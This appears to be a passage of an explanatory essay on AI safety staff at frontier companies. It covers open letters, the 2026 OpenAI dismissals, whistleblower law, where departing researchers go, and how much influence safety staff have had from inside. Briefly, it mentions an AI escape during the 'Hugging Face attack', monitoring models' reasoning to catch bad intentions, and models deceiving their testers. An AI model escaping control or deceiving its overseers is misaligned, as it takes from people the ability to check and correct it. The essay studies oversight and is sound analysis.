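The statement could still help dissenters. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. An employee who raises the subject can now point out that the company's own research chief signed, and an executive who signed will find it harder to dismiss the danger as a fringe concern. Some signers added comments that went well beyond the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and that the companies must coordinate to slow it down. His comment, published under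 his own name and OpenAI's, comes much closer to dissent.

The more a letter demands, the riskier it is to sign. If a company would dismiss at most five people over a public statement, each of ten signers has up to a one-in-two chance of being dismissed, while each of 1,171 signers has a chance of up to about 1 in 234. But to attract that many people, the organisers need a text that hardly anyone in the industry opposes, including its executives. A letter asking OpenAI to stop training its next model would have been unmistakable dissent, but far fewer people would probably have signed it.

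### Speaking alone

*Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who joined AI companies to make AI safer, but who think the AI race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on building AGI. It urges them to say so publicly and to make clear that they would stop if enough others did.

One reason for safety researchers to dissent openly is that outsiders may take their presence at the company as approval. If many researchers would rather have a ban, those outsiders are mistaken, and only the researchers can correct them. Silence also misleads colleagues about what others think, as Kuran described, and a few honest statements can then change what many people are willing to say.

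However, safety staff need the cooperation of engineers and executives, who may stop inviting a public critic to the meetings where decisions are made. Many good researchers also lack the skill to explain a complicated view to the public, and a journalist can turn a careful estimate into an alarming headline. Someone who does valuable technical work might reasonably leave advocacy to people who are better at it.

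These are good reasons not to become a campaigner, but much weaker reasons not to state one's view plainly once. Joe Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic before he started there, and the company hired him anyway. A researcher who thinks that even one such statement would end their influence should lower their estimate of how much good they can do by staying. Other companies may not be as tolerant, though, and Anthropic may not tolerate criticism of a particular executive.

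### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

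OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information policies (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. In a public post on October 9, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the details.

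The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote on X. The letter adds that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along.

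Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch bad intentions. He says senior people at OpenAI knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which reported in September on concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

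OpenAI and Wang may agree that she opened the email and disagree only about whether doing so was misconduct. Whether Korbak broke a rule depends on messages that outsiders have not seen. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold them, such as privacy or sensitive content, but outsiders then cannot check its claim. Balesni says OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety" over its interests as a corporation, but he is inferring its motive and cannot check it either. The three may also have broken rules, and OpenAI might have overlooked the same breaches by quieter employees. Testing that would require knowing how the company has treated comparable breaches by other staff.

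Korbak's role would have been delicate under any management. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only one week of the agents' activity. An employee who passes information to an auditor can easily offend one side or the other when the company is limiting what the auditor may see.

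None of the three describes what they did as whistleblowing. They say they were doing their assigned work, and their letter expresses great pride in OpenAI. If their account is right, staff who never meant to defy anyone are also in danger, and keeping their opinions to themselves would not protect them. The three therefore ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also ask the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve the monitorability of its models. If OpenAI's account is right, clear rules already existed, and the company could reduce its staff's fear by publishing them.

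### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also followed a dispute about information. By his account, summarised in the blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The company reprimanded him for sharing it and later fired him for leaking a different document. He says that document contained nothing confidential and that he shared it in line with normal practice. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

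If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the company punished him for taking the step that De George requires before anyone goes public. An employee who expects a reprimand for writing to the board has less reason to try internal channels and may go straight to the press or say nothing.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a third case, from January 2026, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff judge for themselves why their colleague was fired.

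OpenAI gave a reason other than dissent in each of the three episodes. A company that was retaliating would likely do the same, since few employers admit to retaliation. But a company that tolerates criticism and enforces its rules would likely also dismiss some critics for other reasons, because people who raise alarms tend to share more information with more people, and so break more rules. The cases establish that critics at OpenAI have lost their jobs, but they don't establish why.

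### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Research on other industries gives some idea of how often people face retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, although the rates vary widely. In 2008 a team led by A. J. Brown published a survey of 7,663 Australian public servants in 118 agencies. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 22 percent said managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees. Roughly a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals.

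The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a much higher rate in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names were public, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

These results are compatible because the studies count different people. The surveys of public servants include many routine reports to a supervisor, while the fraud study covers only scandals that became public. Suppose that 1,000 people report a problem, and that retaliation affects 20 percent of the 950 who report internally and 80 percent of the 50 who go public. Whistleblowing would look fairly safe in a survey of all 1,000, since 230 of them, or 23 percent, suffered retaliation, but it would look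 ruinous in a study of only the 50 who went public.

For AI safety staff, the lower rates are probably the better guide to the risk of raising a concern with a manager, and the higher rate to the risk of exposing serious misconduct under one's own name. None of these studies covered people who only stated an opinion or signed a letter. The studies also rely largely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and some whistleblowers may have blamed retaliation for a setback that had another cause. The studies leave out people who kept silent because they expected the worst, which would make reporting look safer than it would have been for them.

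AI researchers can probably find new work more easily than most of these whistleblowers, unless rival companies avoid known critics. But the researchers may also have more to lose, since much of their pay can be in unvested shares.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of these laws written for AI companies. It bars retaliation and forbids contracts that stop covered employees, broadly the safety staff, from making protected reports. Under the text published by FindLaw, a dismissed employee must show in court that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports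 with their directors every quarter. These requirements resemble the second demand of the Right to Warn letter, although the letter also asked for an independent organisation to receive reports.

California's SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR, so a safety researcher who posts a warning on X gets no protection from the law for the post itself.

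Second, where no law has been broken, the danger must amount to a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The Institute for Law & AI objects that nobody can calculate such figures for a new kind of risk, so cautious employees may keep quiet. A memo like Aschenbrenner's, about weak security against theft, might not qualify unless its writer could connect the theft to one of those outcomes.

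Staff can avoid the threshold by reporting a violation of SB 53 instead. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reasonably believes the company is ignoring its framework can report that, even if the expected harm is small. This would often be the safer choice for someone worried about a particular test or safeguard.

Third, SB 53 leaves out contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing, and the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. Early drafts covered more people, but late amendments narrowed them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An employee can still sue for damages, which could cost a company far more than the fine. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the state could make up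 for some of the law's weaknesses by interpreting it generously.

By August 2026, Congress had considered a broader rule but not passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. A year later, Legisletter's tracker page *S. 1792* showed no further action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote.

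The bill would protect staff who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Hugging Face attack. They write that it is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body. According to the National Whistleblower Center, the bill would let staff who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive their rights.

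The bill has gaps too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out the outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. The version in the defence bill does cover contractors. Like SB 53, the bill is meant to protect reports to the authorities or inside the company, rather than open letters.

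Federal action could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive depends on the final wording. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill but insisted that Congress must never trade whistleblower protections for preemption.

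The European Union goes furthest towards protecting people who speak in public. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, former staff, contractors, and relatives who might suffer for a report. It also protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act.

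EU whistleblower protection covers only reports of breaches of EU law. The AI Act widens what counts as a breach by requiring companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But a researcher who thinks a company is endangering the world while following every rule would have no breach to report. Most safety staff at the leading companies also work in the United States, and someone OpenAI dismisses in San Francisco may find it hard to rely on a European directive.

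A researcher who wants to dissent at an American company has the most legal protection for a confidential report to a regulator or a superior, and much less for public statements that would correct outsiders' impressions. Someone who first files a protected report, keeps a record of it and only then speaks publicly has a stronger claim if the company retaliates, because the company would have to prove that the report was not the reason.

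## Where staff go when they leave, and who replaces them

When a company fires a dissenter or a worried researcher resigns, a competitor may gain that person's skills. People who back a leader they distrust often fear this outcome on a larger scale. They argue that if the leader fell, many staff would leave, join a less careful company, and continue their work there about as fast.

The feared outcome requires three things to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 60 percent chance of a mass departure, a 50 percent chance that most of the leavers would then choose a worse company, and a 50 percent chance that the work would keep its pace if both happened. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent, which is much lower than the chance of any one step. A 15 percent chance of something terrible can still be a good reason to act.

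### Microsoft as the feared destination

OpenAI's staff said in their November 2023 letter that they might leave for Microsoft, so their case is easier to check than most. According to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft had the papers ready for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (Responsible Artificial Intelligence) by the evening after Sam Altman's firing. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, then publicly offered OpenAI's staff roles at matching compensation, according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

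The staff who threatened to leave for Microsoft might not have gone. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report in which current and former employees called the threat a bluff. Microsoft's promise was only verbal, and one employee doubted that the company would pay for lost equity. Another said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the major companies. Staff would also have missed out on a planned sale of their OpenAI shares.

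SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, took the opposite view at the time, expecting Microsoft to give long-serving employees packages worth more than $10 million and strong incentives to "accelerate". The $25 billion estimate suggests Microsoft was more willing to pay than some employees believed. The employees who called the threat a bluff did so after Altman's return, when nobody could test that claim.

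Some people had left OpenAI before Microsoft offered them anything. Greg Brockman quit on the day of Altman's firing, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, resigned that night with a handful of other researchers. So a core group would probably have followed Altman without the offer, but their resignations are little evidence of what the other 700 would have done.

Those 700 also had other places to go. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was recruiting them too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. In a deposition, he called losing the staff to competitors "the worst outcome". Without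 Nadella's offer, they might well have gone to several different companies.

### How careful Microsoft was

Microsoft's published safety policies were about as careful as OpenAI's. Three weeks before the firing, six companies published their policies at the British government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored them against 42 practices that the government recommended, with up to two points for each practice. Anthropic got 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

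But Microsoft's policy relied on OpenAI's. To explain how it would manage the risks of increasingly capable models, Microsoft referred readers to a policy that OpenAI had not finished. Microsoft also said that a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with OpenAI, reviewed powerful models before release, and that it did a second review of its own. Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, only 15 months after the crisis.

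Microsoft's conduct gave more cause for concern. It launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Mollman (2023) reports that a *New York Times* columnist was "deeply unsettled" by a two-hour conversation with it. OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the early model could give bizarre answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

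Daniel Kokotajlo made a more serious charge in 2024. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. NZ Herald reports that Microsoft's spokesperson denied at the time that the tests used any OpenAI model. An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation supported Kokotajlo, finding that Microsoft had bypassed the board and gone ahead against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. But Kokotajlo said that the board, once it knew, did nothing to stop a wider release. If so, OpenAI's representation on the board did not provide much protection.

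Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who signed the staff letter because she feared Microsoft, had some grounds for thinking it less careful than OpenAI. But if most of the staff had moved, the new Microsoft unit would have had the same leader and largely the same researchers. The main difference would have been who could overrule them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board could, though its oversight was already weak, since two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

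The work could have resumed fairly quickly at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and, through its investments, had OpenAI's know-how and a licence to use its technology, according to testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra (2026). But if Microsoft was as slow as the employee quoted by Business Insider believed, moving there would have delayed the next models, which many safety researchers would welcome. Microsoft would have been clearly worse for safety than OpenAI only if it was both less careful and reasonably fast.

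### Movement between companies in ordinary times

Recruitment data show where people go when there is no crisis. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks employment histories, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (reported in Fortune, 2025). Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent.

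*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more recent analysis, which the data firm Zeki compiled from public information in August 2026. The analysis covers 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026.

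These ratios partly reflect growth, because a company that hires quickly will have a high ratio even if many people quit. Zeki also estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, about 7 people left Anthropic and about 21 left OpenAI for every 100 such staff each had at the start of the year.

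Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, ranked Anthropic first in every domain and placed OpenAI and DeepMind in the top three. At least 39 percent of DeepMind's leavers therefore joined another top-three company, and at least 21 percent joined a company ranked lower. However, no company scored above C- in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

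A researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind therefore has little reason to assume that colleagues who leave will choose a less careful employer. Anthropic staff have more reason to assume this, because all the company's rivals have lower grades, but Anthropic also loses the fewest people. Neither dataset separates safety staff from other researchers, and neither shows what would happen if a popular chief executive left and invited everyone to follow. People do follow admired colleagues. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him there.

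Staff who leave a company together sometimes split up later. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Mira Murati worried about losing researchers to rivals. She later left and founded a rival, Thinking Machines. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, but by January 2026 it was losing researchers, at least one of them to OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that by August, four of its co-founders had left within a year.

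### The destinations of safety staff

The best-known safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly stayed in AI. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the month he left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work after Leike, joined Anthropic in August and moved to Thinking Machines in 2025. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy, joined the Institute for Law & AI.

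In 2026 Benton left Anthropic for the evaluator METR. Lilian Weng led safety research at OpenAI before leaving in 2024 and co-founding Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026, *The Information* reported that Weng was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors, the kind of research that worries many safety staff most.

| Destination | Examples | Effect on the companies' race |
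|---|---|---|
| Another AI company | Leike and Schulman to Anthropic, Sutskever to Safe Superintelligence, Weng to Thinking Machines | The skills stay among the competitors |
| Independent evaluator | Benton to METR | The companies lose labour, and outsiders get better at checking them |
| Government | Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute, after founding a research non-profit | The state gains expertise |
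| Other | Kokotajlo to forecasting, O'Keefe to legal research | The companies lose labour, and the public debate gains a specialist |

Christiano's route shows that these moves can be temporary. He left OpenAI in 2021 and was on its board by October 2026.

The table lists prominent people whose moves attracted attention, so it cannot show how common each destination is. Less famous researchers may have gone to Meta or xAI without anyone reporting it. Still, nobody in the table left for a company that the 2025 index placed outside its top three, unless the two start-ups count.

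The letter also did little to keep people at OpenAI. Sutskever signed it and left six months later. Murati left within a year, and by August 2024 nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. Bringing Altman back may only have delayed their departure. A defender of the letter can reply that they left gradually and chose where to go, whereas in November 2023 many might have gone to Microsoft together.

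### What Anthropic's founding shows

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI with several colleagues in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. This is the clearest example of a departing group changing the industry. In the week of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Fortune (2023) cited their departure as the worst case that the company could now expect to see repeated.

Relations with Altman had already broken down, according to a *New Yorker* account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman told the siblings that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. They called in the executive, who denied saying so, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman says he remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

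Supporters of leaving can point out that this group founded a company that says it puts safety first, rather than joining a less careful competitor. In Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' review, it was the only one of six companies to have published a policy for managing risk as its models grew more capable. It later gave Leike somewhere to continue his research, an option that might not have existed if the Amodeis had decided that OpenAI was the lesser evil.

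But the work continued, and quickly. By 2026 Anthropic was among the companies with the strongest models, giving OpenAI and Google another rival. Former employees such as Shaya Zarkesh blame Anthropic for speeding up the race. OpenAI does not seem to have slowed down much either. Within two years of the split it released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months.

Whether Anthropic's founders helped safety by leaving OpenAI depends on what they would have achieved by staying, which nobody can observe. They might have restrained Altman, or he might have pushed them aside. Their example also may not apply to a researcher deciding today. They left as a group that could attract investors, before frontier models became so expensive, and Thinking Machines has struggled to keep its founders even with $2 billion. Most people who leave now will join an existing organisation.

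### Who fills the empty posts

When Sutskever's departure from OpenAI became public in 2024, the company immediately named Pachocki to replace him as chief scientist, but it dissolved the Superalignment team that Sutskever and Leike had led. In that case the fear that a less careful person would take over the safety post was mistaken, because there was no longer a team to lead.

Some of the work continued, since Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also created a board committee on safety and security and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, as a director. These changes may have improved oversight, but a director who reviews decisions a few times a year can't take over researchers' daily experiments.

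The pool of replacements is small. The 14 or so AGI safety staff OpenAI lost in 2024 equal roughly 2 percent of the world's full-time technical safety researchers, based on the 2025 survey of the field. Many of the remaining researchers already worked for a competitor or had their own reasons to avoid OpenAI. New people can train for the work, but they will take time to match someone like Leike.

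Companies can increase their safety headcount much faster if they define safety work broadly. Microsoft reported that its "responsible AI community" grew from 350 members to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. That is many times the size of OpenAI's AGI safety group, but belonging to such a community does not show that someone can tell whether a powerful model is deceiving its testers. A researcher who wants to know who would replace them would do better to ask about that skill than about job titles.

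Whether a post stays empty after a resignation also depends on what limits the team's size. If executives cap the number of posts and many good people apply, the next candidate fills the vacancy. If the team already has vacancies it cannot fill, the resignation adds another.

### How substitutes weaken exit

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales studied a similar problem in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, a company that harms the public can pay to become clean. When socially minded investors sell their shares in protest, the lower price attracts investors who don't mind the harm, and they buy many of those shares. A customer boycott loses force in a similar way, because cheaper goods attract customers who don't care. The company becomes clean only if the remaining loss exceeds the cost of changing.

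Shareholders who stay can vote instead. A shareholder who imagines casting the deciding vote compares the whole benefit to society with their own small share of the cost, so even a slightly altruistic one may vote for the clean option. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting produces the best outcome if most investors are at least slightly altruistic, but that exit is more effective if most are purely selfish.

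Their case for voice is weaker at AI companies, because employees cannot outvote a chief executive. When almost all of OpenAI's staff acted together in 2023, their power came from threatening to leave. The point about substitutes still applies well, and a simple supply-and-demand calculation shows how much the effect of leaving depends on how scarce substitutes are.

Suppose that ten researchers leave and the company raises pay to replace them. Let s be the number of new people whom each extra $100,000 of salary attracts, and d the number of posts that the company gives up because researchers now cost that much more. The share of the lost labour that stays lost is d / (s + d). The numbers here are invented:

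- If s is 4 and d is 1, the company raises pay by $200,000, attracts eight replacements and gives up two posts.
- If s is 1 and d is 4, the same rise attracts only two replacements, and the company gives up eight posts.

Investors who sell their shares are easy to replace because shares in a company are interchangeable. Elite researchers are not, and Curi describes the best of them as extraordinarily scarce, so s is probably low for them, which makes exit more powerful. But a company that pays one person hundreds of millions of dollars does not seem to want many fewer researchers when they become more expensive, so d is probably low too. Scarcity alone therefore does not guarantee that a resignation will slow the company down. For safety staff, d may be higher, since executives under commercial pressure might find a safety post easier to give up.

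Employees also differ from investors in that they take their skills with them when they leave. If a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, the companies as a group lose no labour. If OpenAI then hires a replacement from DeepMind, the vacancy moves to DeepMind. A researcher who leaves for METR or a government does reduce the companies' combined labour, until someone new to the field fills the vacancy.

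## How much influence safety staff have had from inside

If a replacement could do much of a safety researcher's work, or the researcher could do it from outside, the case for staying depends on how much the researcher can influence the company's decisions. Staff have reason to overstate this influence because they want to believe they were right to stay, and executives because they want the company to look open to criticism. A company's actions are better evidence than either account, but a decision that pleased safety staff may have had other causes. Assessing each case therefore means asking what the staff wanted, what they did about it, and whether the company would have done the same without them. Most of the cases come from OpenAI because so many of its internal disputes have become public.

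### The computing power promised to Superalignment

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, tried to get it from inside the company, and Leike complained publicly only when he resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) lists OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power among that month's revelations. By then the company had broken up the team.

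The promise was easier to break than it looked. It covered four years with no amount due in any particular month, so the team could not point to a missed deadline. It was also a share of a fixed amount of computing power, so it would shrink relative to OpenAI's total as that total grew. If the total had doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), everything promised would have come to only 5 percent of it by mid-2025.

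The failure could have happened even if executives were not hostile to safety research. ChatGPT's success had created huge demand for the same chips. Sutskever had also lost his board seat after voting to fire Altman, which left the team without its most powerful advocate. Still, the team failed to secure the chips despite having a public promise and two of the best-known researchers in the field.

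OpenAI broke up another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. The remaining members moved to other groups. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had left in May, warned that technology companies can disempower critics if they "sow division among those raising concerns". Reorganisation can have this effect even if nobody intends it. The company may employ as many safety staff as before, but people who worked on the same problem no longer share a manager who can ask for resources on their behalf.

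### Keeping quiet to stay effective

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and saw that officials who doubted the Vietnam War failed to stop it. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, blamed this partly on what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness was a mixture of training, style and connections that made powerful people listen to him. Officials feared losing it if they objected too often, so they gave way on one issue to be effective on later ones. They also stayed in their jobs, because leaving would mean giving up even a small chance of preventing something bad.

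A calculation with invented numbers shows how choices that seem sensible can add up to permanent silence. Suppose a safety researcher could object to a risky product launch this year and would have a 20 percent chance of stopping it. Objecting would annoy the executives and cut the researcher's chance of stopping next year's launch from 30 percent to 10 percent. The researcher has a 70 percent chance of still having the job by then.

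If both launches are equally dangerous, objecting now gains 0.2 and loses 0.7 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.14, so the researcher should speak. If next year's launch is twice as dangerous, the loss doubles to 0.28, and the researcher should keep quiet. Keeping quiet becomes the better choice once next year's launch is about 1.4 times as dangerous as this year's.

Many safety staff expect each generation of models to be more dangerous than the last. A researcher who expects the danger to grow by half every year will therefore keep quiet this year to save their influence for the next, and next year the same reasoning will lead them to wait again. They kept quiet on the assumption that they would speak later, so if they never do, the influence they saved is wasted.

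If Thomson's trap holds, worried staff at AI companies will say little while they have access, and outsiders will learn of their objections when they leave. The departures of 2024 fit this fairly well, since Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time before he said so publicly. The events of 2026 fit less well, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks stated their fears while working at Anthropic, and hundreds of OpenAI's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", although OpenAI's research leaders had made it safe for them to sign.

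The trap may be returning at OpenAI. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, Korbak and colleagues wrote that former co-workers had become afraid to raise concerns in ways that used to be normal. Their dismissal gave them reason to think the worst of the company's effect on morale, but an employee who saw three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs could easily conclude that objecting had become riskier.

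### The tolerated dissenter

Some officials in Thomson's account did speak up, but it made little difference. When Under Secretary of State George Ball began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed it when his own boss called him a "favorite dove".

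Hirschman drew on this account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, where he argued that an official dissenter loses power by becoming predictable. Colleagues can discount the dissenter's objections in advance, and they have little reason to fear that someone who has settled into the role will resign.

Researchers who speak up avoid the effectiveness trap of staying quiet to preserve their influence. But if they warn about every launch and stay after each one, executives may learn that they can ignore the warnings. A tolerated dissenter may still slow things down, since Thomson acknowledged that the Vietnam War might have escalated faster if George Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

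Leaders can also use doubters to calm other doubters. Thomson's senior colleague, who had serious reservations about the war, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, including meetings with outraged clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An AI company could similarly send its most worried researchers to reassure legislators, who would trust them because they were worried.

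If Hirschman is right, AI companies will listen politely to dissenters and then do what they had planned. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" internally, "and that's a good thing", but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies. That would leave OpenAI's dissenters in roughly the same position as Ball. But few companies would admit that their employees had forced them to change course, so the events of 2026 are a better test of Hirschman's argument than the spokesperson's statement.

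### Greg Brockman's second donation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it backs candidates who favour the AI industry. It said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $25 million in 2025 and the same amount in 2026. Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity, but OpenAI employees saw the donations as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation, and some criticised them openly.

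*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post on AI policy on June 1, 2026. The published version said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on the company's Slack that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

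This is the clearest sign of staff influence in 2026, because Brockman cited the staff's discomfort as a reason in a message he did not publish. But he was writing to the people he wanted to placate, and he may have had other reasons. The donation was due in the first quarter, so it was late by April. In May he had said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in describing the reversal as a defeat.

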